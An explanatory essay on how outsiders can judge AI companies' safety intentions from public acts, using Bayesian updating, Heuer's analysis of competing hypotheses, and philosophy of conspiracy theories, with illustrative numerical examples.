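# How outsiders can judge the intentions of AI companies from their public behavior

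## What outsiders can see, and why it is ambiguous

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders warn that such systems could escape human control, and most of the companies have published promises about how they will test new models and when they will hold one back. A company can lose revenue or its lead over competitors by keeping such a promise. Outsiders therefore have to guess what the companies will do when safety conflicts with their commercial interests, using public behavior such as announcements, resignations, lawsuits, and the detailed terms of a share sale.

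Outsiders have different reasons to guess at an AI company's intentions. Legislators have to decide whether a voluntary pledge is enough or a law is needed, and voters have to decide which legislators to back. Investors want to know how much profit the company would give up for safety. An engineer with a job offer is deciding what to help build, and a journalist has to decide whether to report an announcement as news or as marketing. Rival companies may have the hardest decision, since a company that slows down because a competitor promised to do the same will fall behind if the promise was insincere.

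OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company. Meta and Microsoft also build models, as do Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

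Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities in a model call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In them, companies make conditional promises. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Eight of the twelve policies describe conditions under which the company would halt development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the companies run many of the tests themselves, and all twelve policies allow for revisions.

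### What is on view

The public record is thin. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 disclosure items, and the average fell to 40 points from 58 the year before. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index used a rewritten list of items and added new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed how much computing power and energy its model had used, but in 2025 it did not.

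Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens once people start using a model. They publish more about safety tests, but outsiders often can't check the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and that only some let third parties examine a model before release.

Leaders' statements don't settle a company's intentions either. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public material and a survey. The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its graders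 chose their own weights, so the letter grades are best read as informed opinion. A skeptical reader can, however, check whether the leaders' statements match the companies' conduct.

Outsiders can see many governance events, which are public acts or conflicts that bear on how an AI company is run, such as a dismissal, a policy change, a lawsuit or a delayed model. But almost any of these events can be explained in more than one way.

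### One act, opposite motives

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and that the government have the power to block the training or release of a model. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cited this alongside similar appeals from rival companies and concluded, "Maybe we should believe them." David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Sacks argued that the new duties are fixed costs that a giant can absorb but a startup cannot. An antitrust suit over similar calls in September offers a third reading, alleging that they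 were unlawful coordination at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

Either fear or self-interest could explain the appeal. A company that is afraid of its own product has reason to want a law, because competitors will overtake it if it slows down alone, but so does a company that wants to burden smaller rivals. One person can also have both motives. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was surely sincere and also thought the September proposals "would be good for his business". R Street, a free-market think tank, similarly says that alliances between industries and campaigners "need not be cynical", but that the resulting rules tend to burden small firms and newcomers most.

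Outsiders can infer little about a company's motives from its call for regulation alone. They would learn more from what economists call a costly signal, an act that a company with worse motives would not find worth copying.

### What counts as an intention

Baker's judgment that Amodei was sincere concerns what Amodei feels. To forecast what a company will do, outsiders need to know its intention, meaning what its decision-makers are disposed to do when safety and advantage conflict, regardless of what they say or feel. This disposition can stay hidden, since a company may be ready to drop a safeguard for years before a rival's release gives it a reason to. Without such pressure, the safe choice is mostly also the profitable one. For example, no company wants to sell a model that leaks its customers' data. A clean record from these periods is therefore weak evidence of how the company would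 act when safety and profit conflict.

Under this definition of intention, a person can be sincere and still have the wrong disposition. Someone who dreads powerful AI may honestly conclude that the world is safer if their own company builds it first, and cut corners to get there. Dispositions also come in degrees. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks in late 2026. This is evidence that the company will accept a delay of about six weeks, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a delay of a year.

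It is also not obvious whose intentions to judge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, describes a company where several groups hold power. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. An entity that belongs to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees have a special class of shares with votes on a few limited matters, and outside investors have ordinary shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can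 overrule the trust. If that is right, the outcome of a dispute between trustees and founders over a dangerous model could depend on what employees wanted.

OpenAI divides power differently. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of the business and can replace directors at any time, but when the company reorganized in October 2025 the foundation held only 26% of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest. Formal control may not determine what the company does, so an outsider who studies only the board's intentions can predict wrongly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week.

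Outsiders can therefore predict what a company will do even if it has no single motive, provided they ask who would make the particular decision and who could reverse it. Staff opinion matters more where staff have votes or can credibly threaten to leave. According to reporting cited by VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are now too dangerous to release, and some want to stop training new ones, but those employees do not set the training schedule.

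### Safety-washing and staged conflict

Much of the suspicion about AI companies is that they are safety-washing, which means leading people to think a company or product is safer, or safety a higher priority, than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s after seeing hotels ask guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, a practice that also saved the hotels money on laundry.

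The towel cards probably did save some water, and some hotel managers were no doubt sincere. The cards could still be greenwashing, because washing depends on whether people get an inflated impression, which can happen even when the benefits are real and nobody lies. By the same definition, a company that advertises its safety work heavily is not safety-washing if the work is as good as it claims.

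AI researchers also use the term more narrowly. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies it to passing off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. If scores on a "safety" test rise whenever a model gets bigger and more capable, a company can report steady progress on safety without having done any work aimed at it.

A graver accusation is staged conflict, a public quarrel that the apparent opponents have secretly agreed to have. A company might do this because it looks principled if it seems to suffer for its principles. People use the charge loosely, but a quarrel is staged only if the parties secretly agreed to it. Two parties who truly disagree may both perform for the public, and a company may pick a real fight because it expects the publicity to help, but those quarrels are opportunistic rather than staged. The need for a secret agreement makes staged conflict less likely from the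 outset than safety-washing, which a company can do on its own, because at least two organizations must keep the same secret.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an opinion

If most events fit several explanations, an outsider needs some way to count an event for what it is worth and no more. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability that bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, does this. Its simplest form uses odds:

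odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability given to an explanation before the new evidence is counted, expressed here as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test, and an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that it would keep the promise under pressure, which is odds of 1 to 4. The company then delays a profitable product to finish its safety testing. The outsider judges that a company that would keep its promise is three times as likely to do this as one that wouldn't. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so the outsider's estimate rises to 3/7, or about 43%.

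The same calculation is easier to follow with a hundred imaginary companies, of which twenty would keep the promise and eighty would break it. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second delay the product, that makes twelve companies from the first group and sixteen from the second. Twelve of the twenty-eight companies that delay would therefore keep the promise, which is again 43%.

To judge what a delay shows, an outsider has to compare how likely responsible and irresponsible companies are to delay a product. An admirer who says that a responsible company would delay is giving only half of that comparison, as is a cynic who says that irresponsible companies delay too. Sixteen irresponsible companies did delay, and this company is still more likely than not to break its word, but the delay has more than doubled the outsider's estimate that it will keep it. If both sorts of company are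 equally likely to do something, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This may be roughly the case for appeals for regulation.

Any observer, trusting or suspicious, who would think better of the company for delaying should think worse of it for not delaying. Eight keepers and sixty-four breakers did not delay, so an outsider who sees no delay should drop from 20% to about 11%. A more trusting observer, who began at 4 to 1 in the company's favor, would go to 12 to 1 after a delay, or 92%. The two observers would still disagree after seeing a delay, but both would have moved in the same direction, and they could see that their disagreement comes from their different priors.

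Using Bayes's rule requires stating judgments, such as the "three times" in the example, explicitly enough that others can dispute them. The rule does not provide these numbers, and nobody has a sample of a hundred AI companies from which to estimate them.

### Two ways to be wrong

At 43% an outsider still has to act, and can go wrong in two ways.

One mistake is to trust a company that will not keep its word. An official who does so holds off on writing a law, and may discover the mistake only after the company has released something it cannot recall. Misplaced trust also weakens incentives, because a company that can attract customers, recruits and lenient regulators with a pledge alone has little reason to pay for the safeguards it promised.

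The opposite error is to dismiss a company that would have kept its word. The harm is harder to see because it consists of things that never happen. Olson judged in September 2026 that lack of trust in the companies made swift oversight unlikely. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. If the warnings were honest, those weeks were wasted. Dismissing every company also gives each one less reason to show restraint, since it gets no credit for doing so.

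How much confidence is enough depends on how much harm each error would do. If the odds that the company will keep its word are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, trusting it is the better bet only if wrongly dismissing it would do more than four-thirds as much harm as wrongly trusting it. An engineer who joins the wrong company can resign, so misplaced trust may do fairly little harm. For an official who fears an irreversible accident, the harm is very large. The engineer and the official can therefore reasonably make different choices even if they agree on the probability.

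Unlike the engineer, officials can choose rules that do not depend on the company's motives. Whether an audit requirement is a good law does not depend on whether the company that asked for it was frightened or greedy. Motives matter most where the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to rewrite the framework that set the threshold.

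## Listing the rival explanations and weighing evidence between them

Bayes's rule can only compare explanations that someone has thought of. Arguments about AI companies often consider just two, that a company is sincere or that it is faking, and anyone who chooses between them will be wrong whenever the truth is something else. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, warned in "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" (1999) that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He wrote that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect, see that the evidence supports it and stop looking, although most of the same evidence would support other answers too. An outsider should therefore write down the possible explanations before judging an event.

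### Five explanations instead of two

Suppose a company delays a model, publishes a promise or asks for regulation. At least five explanations are possible:

- Firm conviction: the decision-makers believe the danger is real, and they will bear the cost of acting on that belief even while a rival pulls ahead.
- Yielding conviction: they believe it and will bear some cost, but they give way once competition makes the cost high.
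- Convenient conviction: they believe it, and they act on it where doing so also serves the company.
- Indifference dressed as concern: they care little about the danger, and they take the precautions that customers, recruits or officials will notice.
- Secret arrangement: the company has privately agreed with a rival, an official or a supposed opponent on what the public will see.

Sincere leaders can have any of the three kinds of conviction, so knowing that a leader is sincere is not enough to predict what the company will do.

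Anthropic may be an example of a company that held sincere convictions but gave way on them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety framework, later explained why version 3.0 dropped the framework's binding commitments. He said the earlier version had put the company under heavy pressure to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. The article blames a system in which companies write their own rules and grade themselves, and does not accuse anyone of negligence. But an indifferent company could have given the same account as Karnofsky, so his account alone cannot show which explanation is right.

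Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals that three leaders had made by July 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, and Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Axios pointed out that all three companies already have the lawyers and security teams such rules would require. Convenient conviction would explain the proposals, since each leader may sincerely want rules that also suit his company.

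### Arranged, provoked or exploited

Public conflicts need their own list of explanations. If a company quarrels with a government department over safety and gains customers as a result, the two sides may have arranged the quarrel. One side may also have provoked it by making a demand it expected the other to refuse. Or neither side may have wanted a quarrel, and the company merely exploited it afterwards.

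A quarrel is staged only if the opponents conspired to arrange it. A company can provoke or exploit a quarrel on its own.

A company would advertise its stand whether it had arranged the quarrel, provoked it or merely exploited it. Its gain is therefore not evidence that the quarrel was staged, though people often treat it as such. Suppose an outsider gives the three explanations probabilities of 2%, 18% and 80% respectively. An advertisement the day after the quarrel should not change those figures.

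A draft of the advertisement from a week before the quarrel would be much better evidence. Say there is a 50% chance of finding such a draft if the quarrel was arranged or provoked, and a 5% chance if the company only exploited it, since some companies prepare for quarrels they hope to avoid. Finding the draft would then raise the probability of a provoked quarrel from 18% to 64%. The probability of an arranged one would rise only to 7%, because the company would be just as likely to plan ahead if the other side knew nothing about it. An outsider needs evidence about both sides to favor an arranged quarrel over a provoked one, such as private contact between them about what each would say, or a punishment that was loudly announced but never carried out.

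### Asking what each explanation predicts

Heuer told analysts to ask what they should expect to see, and not to see, if each explanation were true. A company with firm conviction would hold back a model that failed its tests even while a rival sold an equivalent one. A company whose conviction yields would show restraint in calm periods but rewrite its promise soon after a rival's release. If the conviction were merely convenient, the company would take useful precautions whether or not anyone was watching, while an indifferent company would neglect the ones nobody could see. If there were a secret arrangement, the parties would have been in contact and each would get some benefit.

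Heuer recommended a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then works across each row, asking how well that item of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, just as a fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. Heuer's invented example concerned whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement didn't help answer the question, because he might threaten and do nothing, or promise peace and attack. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents did help, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate.

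The table below does the same for two acts by an imaginary AI company, using probabilities instead of Heuer's pluses and minuses. First the company publishes a safety framework. Later one of its models fails a test in the framework, and the company holds the model back for three months, although a rival is already selling a similar one. The figures are illustrative.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of publishing a framework | Probability after the framework | Chance of holding the model back | Probability after the delay |
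|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm conviction | 15% | 98% | 16% | 60% | 46% |
| Yielding conviction | 35% | 95% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Convenient conviction | 25% | 95% | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| Indifference | 24% | 90% | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| Secret arrangement | 1% | 90% | 1% | 20% | 1% |

Each explanation's new probability is its old one multiplied by the chance of the act if that explanation is true, scaled so that the five add up to 100%.

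Publishing the framework is very weak evidence of firm conviction, because a company with firm conviction is only 1.09 times as likely to publish one as an indifferent company (98% against 90%). The ratio is even closer to 1 where a law such as California's Senate Bill 53 requires publication. Failure to publish would be stronger evidence of indifference, since an indifferent company is five times as likely not to publish (10% against 2%). The framework's contents may also be informative, but they are separate evidence.

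The delay is much better evidence because it is more likely under some explanations than others. It raises the probability of firm conviction from 16% to 46% and lowers that of indifference from 23% to 6%. The probability that the company is sincere, counting all three kinds of conviction, is now 93%. But only firm conviction, at 46%, supports a forecast that the company will keep its promises under any pressure. An outsider who had asked only whether the company was sincere might miss this distinction and make that forecast anyway.

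### What tests of Heuer's method found

Heuer's full method, analysis of competing hypotheses, has eight steps. After filling in the table, analysts discard the evidence that fits every explanation and rank the explanations by how much evidence contradicts them. They then recheck the few items that decided the ranking, report on all the explanations, and list future events that would change their minds.

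The ranking rule is the weakest part of the method. In the current version, analysts score each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of an explanation that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, and a rival that scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rival ranks higher because its negative total is −1 rather than −2, even though it explains almost nothing. The method also ignores how probable each explanation was at the start. An outsider who follows it could rank a secret arrangement first because a well-kept secret leaves little evidence to contradict it.

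The same researchers tested the method on fifty British intelligence analysts, after training a randomly chosen half of them to use it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts, such as the languages he spoke. By Bayes's rule, the most likely tribe had a 46% probability. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that 9 of the 25 trained analysts chose that tribe, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who answered. Only 3 trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 untrained ones. Nine of the trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

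Training did have some benefits. Mandel and colleagues found that the trained analysts were better at judging which facts were useful, and Dhami and colleagues found that far more of them checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only contradictions, so the experiment also tested the method as people use it.

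Other results are mixed. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) described an experiment by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, which found that the structured approach did significantly better than less formal ones. A small study by Lehner and others, which Dhami and colleagues review, found that the method reduced bias toward a first guess among people with no experience as analysts, but not among experienced analysts. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people who knew how to assess witnesses to review a case of child sexual abuse as if the prosecution, the defense or the court had hired them. Those working for the defense stressed the evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the prosecution, and the method made no significant difference. An employee or a campaigner who uses the method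 to judge an AI company should not expect it to remove the bias that comes from their own stake in the answer.

It makes sense to keep Heuer's list of explanations and his practice of checking each piece of evidence against all of them, but to replace his count of contradictions with probabilities. Outsiders can also combine their estimates. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

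### Counting one leak five times

Probabilities can also mislead if they rest on misjudged evidence. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a company keeps its promises, or odds of 4 to 1. A newspaper then obtains a leaked memo suggesting that the company skipped a safety test, and four other outlets repeat the story. The observer judges that such a memo is three times as likely to surface if the company breaks its promises as if it keeps them.

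The memo should cut the odds to 4 to 3, a 57% probability. An observer who counts each of the five stories as new evidence triples the second number five times instead of once. The odds become 4 to 243, and confidence in the company drops below 2%.

People easily mistake repetition for independent evidence. In four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports behind it came from one source as when they came from independent ones. To avoid this mistake, a reader can estimate how much more likely each new story is under one explanation than another, given what is already known. If a second newspaper only repeats the first, that ratio is 1. If its reporters obtain the test records themselves, the ratio might be 2, which would double the odds to 4 to 6, or a 40% probability. Five favorable articles based on one press release are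 likewise a single item of evidence.

### Seeing what the company chose to show

Companies also choose much of what outsiders see. Suppose a company faces ten decisions in a year in which safety conflicts with speed. It has a 90% chance of choosing safety each time if it is the kind of company that keeps its promises, and a 50% chance if it is not. The company publicizes four decisions in which it chose safety.

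The company picked the four decisions it publicized from ten, so they are only weak evidence that it keeps its promises. A promise-keeping company is almost certain to have at least four decisions like these among its ten, and the other kind of company has them 83% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, and an outsider who starts at 20% confidence should rise only to 23%. An outsider who mistook the four for a fair sample would count each as 1.8 times as likely in a promise-keeping company, multiply to get a ratio of about 10.5, and end up at 72%. Four out of four would have been strong evidence if the company had committed in advance to report all ten decisions, or if an auditor had picked the four at random.

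*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment on a similar problem. Participants chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. Some were told that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. In the tycoon's version, rocks were more informative than gold because the tycoon never put them there. Participants did learn more from rocks in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, although they leaned toward optimism overall.

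A company's publicity department tends to release favorable news, so bad news that the company itself releases deserves extra weight. A rival or a hostile litigant tends to release unfavorable news, so someone who reads only the documents that an opponent chose to put in a lawsuit is also looking at a selected sample.

### Explaining away a failed prediction

Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a company's safety policy is only for show, and predicts that the company will drop it rather than lose a big customer. The company loses the customer and keeps the policy. The observer now says that the company will drop the policy once it has sold shares to the public.

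Gershman calls such additions auxiliary hypotheses, and explains that they can protect a central belief by taking the blame when a prediction fails. This can be reasonable. The observer's prediction rested on the belief that the policy was for show and also on the assumption that a pretender would drop it for this customer, and the assumption may have been the mistake. But the belief should still lose some probability:

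new probability = old probability × (1 − a) / (1 − a × old probability)

Here a is the probability that the assumption holds if the central belief is true, which we take to be 50%. In 90 of 100 imaginary cases the policy is for show, and in 45 of those the assumption also holds, so the company would have dropped the policy. The company kept it, which rules out those 45 cases. The policy is for show in 45 of the remaining cases and genuine in 10, so the observer's confidence that it is for show should fall from 90% to 82%. The formula assumes that all the remaining cases fit the new evidence equally well.

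One such excuse should lower confidence only a little. If the company also keeps the policy after the share sale, and the observer had again given the new assumption a 50% chance, confidence should fall to 69%. It should fall to 53% after a third failed prediction and to 36% after a fourth. An observer who finds a plausible excuse each time and remains 90% sure has not lowered their confidence for any of them. An admirer who blames every broken promise on a new, temporary emergency makes the same mistake.

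Some assumptions made to protect a theory turn out to be true. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unseen planet, and a year later astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by assuming another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Astronomers could test both assumptions because they knew where to look. The observer who says that a company is waiting until after its share sale to drop the policy should likewise say by what date it will do so, and what would show that the claim is wrong.

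Assumptions about sources need the same treatment, because they can lead people who see the same evidence to disagree more. Gershman discusses a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. The supporters became more convinced that it worked. Later work showed that this could be rational if readers assumed that researchers distort their findings, because a study they disagreed with would then mostly lower their opinion of researchers. Similarly, if an outside evaluator clears an AI company, a reader who already thinks the company controls its evaluators may trust both less. That reader should decide beforehand how likely that control is and what the evaluator would publish if it were independent.

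### Leaving motives out

Some writers think this effort is misplaced. Kim (2026), in *AI Safety Rhetoric*, proposes treating a company's intention as a black box and asking whether its responsible-sounding statements later become rules that bind the company itself. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that Cold War arms control did not depend on trust, because each side could check the other with seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and warns officials against any plan that depends on Altman's consent.

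Ignoring motives has advantages, because a written rule is easier to inspect than a motive, and a company's critics and admirers can agree on whether the company complied. This approach is enough when a rule states exactly what the company must do, outsiders can detect a breach, and someone other than the company can impose a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Under those conditions, a company that does not care about the rule's purpose will behave much like one that does.

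A company's motives matter when the penalty for breaking a rule is too small to deter it. Suppose a company would gain $80 million by skipping a required test, and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $100 million. The expected fine is $50 million, so a company that cares only about money will skip the test, while one firmly convinced that the test matters will run it. A regulator could double the fine, but until it does, it needs to know which kind of company it is dealing with. It also needs to know this when facing dangers that the rule-makers did not foresee.

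Kim's test also takes time. An engineer with a job offer, or a rival deciding whether to match a pause, may have to act long before anyone can see whether a statement has become a binding rule. They have to estimate how the company will behave in the meantime.

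## Judging a claim that events were secretly arranged

In the example of the delayed model, a secret arrangement started with a probability of 1%. Someone more suspicious of AI companies might have started with 20%, and Bayes's rule can't determine which figure is right. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about the closely related question of whether people may doubt an explanation simply because it involves a conspiracy. Many of them use the word broadly. Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* defines a conspiracy theory as any theory about two or more people working together in secret toward some end. A claim that two companies staged a quarrel is a conspiracy theory in this sense, but so is the accepted account of the September 11 attacks, which al-Qaeda planned in secret.

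### Suspecting the whole class or judging each case

Generalists hold that conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion, while particularists hold that people must judge each one on its own evidence, as they would any other theory.

The debate goes back to Karl Popper, who attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the habit of explaining a social event by finding the people who planned it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, since events rarely turn out as anyone intended. Charles Pigden pointed out in 1995 that Popper's target was an extreme view that few people hold, and that his argument has no force against more modest claims, as Hagen (2022) recounts in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*. A plot can also explain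 an event without succeeding. If two companies staged a quarrel to impress customers and the customers ignored it, the plot would still explain the quarrel.

In 1999, Brian Keeley asked whether people could dismiss some class of conspiracy theories on general grounds, much as David Hume had dismissed reports of miracles. He concluded that they could not, because some conspiracies, such as Watergate, had turned out to be real. He still thought that a theory loses credibility if years pass without new evidence for it, or if its believers have to accuse more and more institutions of lying.

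Steve Clarke added that believers in conspiracies tend to give too much weight to people's intentions and too little to their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. For example, if two AI companies publish safety pledges in the same week, they may have coordinated or faced the same legal deadline. Pigden doubts that this error is a reason to distrust conspiracy theories in general, because people often do conspire. Dentith points out that accepted accounts can also explain events by people's intentions, as the account of September 11 does.

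Lee Basham recommends suspending judgment about most conspiracy theories, unless they have internal faults such as contradictions or failed predictions. He argues that people can't estimate how likely a conspiracy is without knowing how open their society is, and they can't know that if successful conspirators have hidden their work. Outsiders judging an AI company face the same difficulty, but legislators and job applicants still have to make decisions, and any decision they make will imply some estimate of how likely a conspiracy is.

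Other philosophers fault the way people hold these beliefs. Quassim Cassam invented a character, Oliver, whose gullibility, cynicism and prejudice lead him to think the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Cassam later treated character as a side issue and described such theories mainly as political propaganda. M. Giulia Napolitano reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for a belief in a conspiracy that its holder shields from all contrary evidence. In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith (2023) replies that these criticisms apply only to some conspiracy theories. For example, an observer who explains away every failed prediction about a company's safety policy has shielded the belief in Napolitano's sense, but one who loses confidence after each failure has not.

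Dentith also thinks that people usually set the prior for a conspiracy too low, because they underestimate how often conspiracies have happened. Some generalists argue instead from the number of past conspiracy theories that were false, as Noordhof (2025) notes in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*. Both sides can be right, because if people conspire often but allege conspiracies even more often, most of the allegations will be false. To judge an alleged staged conflict, an outsider would want to know how often past claims that companies had staged a quarrel proved true. Without that figure, any starting probability is a rough judgment, and the details of the particular claim matter more.

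### Positions in between

Boudry and Napolitano (2023) argue in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* that generalists and particularists have mixed up a dispute about words with a dispute about what is wrong with bad theories. If any theory about a secret plan counts as a conspiracy theory, then everyone who accepts that Watergate happened is a particularist, but if the term covers only unfounded theories, everyone is a generalist. The remaining disagreement is about how far bad conspiracy theories share the same flaws, and people can take any position between the two extremes.

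Noordhof defends the moderate view that believing certain types of conspiracy theory is wrong by default, because they have features that the evidence must first overcome. One such feature is contradicting an official story that the relevant experts support. Contradicting an official story without that support doesn't count against a theory. Noordhof's example is the British government's "dodgy dossier" on Iraq, parts of which allegedly came from a twelve-year-old doctoral thesis.

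Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the existing dispute is verbal, but they reach a generalist conclusion. They propose that a conspiracy theory, in the ordinary sense, is one undermined by the testimony of people better placed to know. If they are right about what the term means, conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class.

Both proposals give weight to independent experts, who are often missing from disputes about AI companies. When a company explains why it dismissed an executive or fell out with a rival, the official story is usually its own press release, and nobody without a stake has seen the documents. Contradicting that kind of story doesn't make a theory less credible, though contradicting what a court or several independent reporters had found after examining the evidence would.

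### Seven questions about a particular claim

Suppose one AI company accuses another of releasing an unsafe model, and the second threatens to sue. A commentator claims that the two chief executives met for dinner and planned the quarrel to make both companies look serious about safety. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for judging claims like this, and critics have found a weakness in each.

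*What would each side gain, and how could they have agreed?* A plot should serve the plotters' goals, so the commentator has to explain why the accused company would agree to look reckless. Each executive would also have needed some assurance that the other would keep the deal. But people with a motive are easy to find. The philosopher Karl Hepfer, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, lists five possible conspirators with plausible motives for killing President Kennedy, including the American mafia, the Russian secret service and Fidel Castro.

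*Which details does each account leave unexplained?* Believers in a plot often point to facts that the official account contradicts or leaves out, which Keeley calls errant data. For instance, the lawyers' letter threatening to sue might be dated before the accusation it answers. That would need explaining, but every account of a complicated event leaves something unexplained. The official account of Kennedy's murder doesn't explain why some witnesses heard more than three shots. Some theories that blame the US government for September 11 can't explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility. An outsider should therefore compare the gaps in both accounts.

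*Has the theory led anyone to discover something new?* In Clarke's example of a theory that did, Watergate reporters used their suspicions to predict correctly how the people involved would behave. The theory that Elvis Presley faked his death led to no such discoveries, such as odd behavior by his relatives. In the case of the two AI companies, the commentator could predict that the threatened lawsuit will never reach a court. Even a true theory may turn up nothing for a while because real conspirators hide evidence, but while that may excuse a lack of evidence, it doesn't make the theory any more probable.

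*How many other people must be lying?* Suppose reporters obtain private emails in which the two executives insult each other. The commentator now has to say the emails are fake, and perhaps that the reporters helped fake them. Keeley thought that a theory which spreads distrust this widely undermines the sources people need to learn anything. Clarke replies that distrust can usually be confined to particular people, as it could with Watergate. It helps to count only people who must have lied knowingly, not those who repeated a false story in good faith.

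*How many people must have taken part, and for how long?* Each extra participant makes a theory less probable, because the claim that three people conspired can't be more probable than the claim that two of them did. But Dentith points out that a plot inside a large organization may involve very few of its members, and Basham argues that powerful conspirators are good at discrediting anyone who talks. The two executives might need only a dozen helpers to stage their quarrel, while thousands of employees believe it is real.

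*Would a participant gain by talking?* Pigden calls a conspiracy defectible if its members would lose little and gain much by revealing it. If an alleged conspiracy would be highly defectible and nobody has come forward, that is a reason to doubt it exists. But Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, warns that what members stand to lose or gain changes over time. An employee whose wealth is in company shares has more to lose before selling them than afterwards. A company can also deliberately give people more to lose, as OpenAI did with exit agreements that put former employees' shares at risk if they criticized it.

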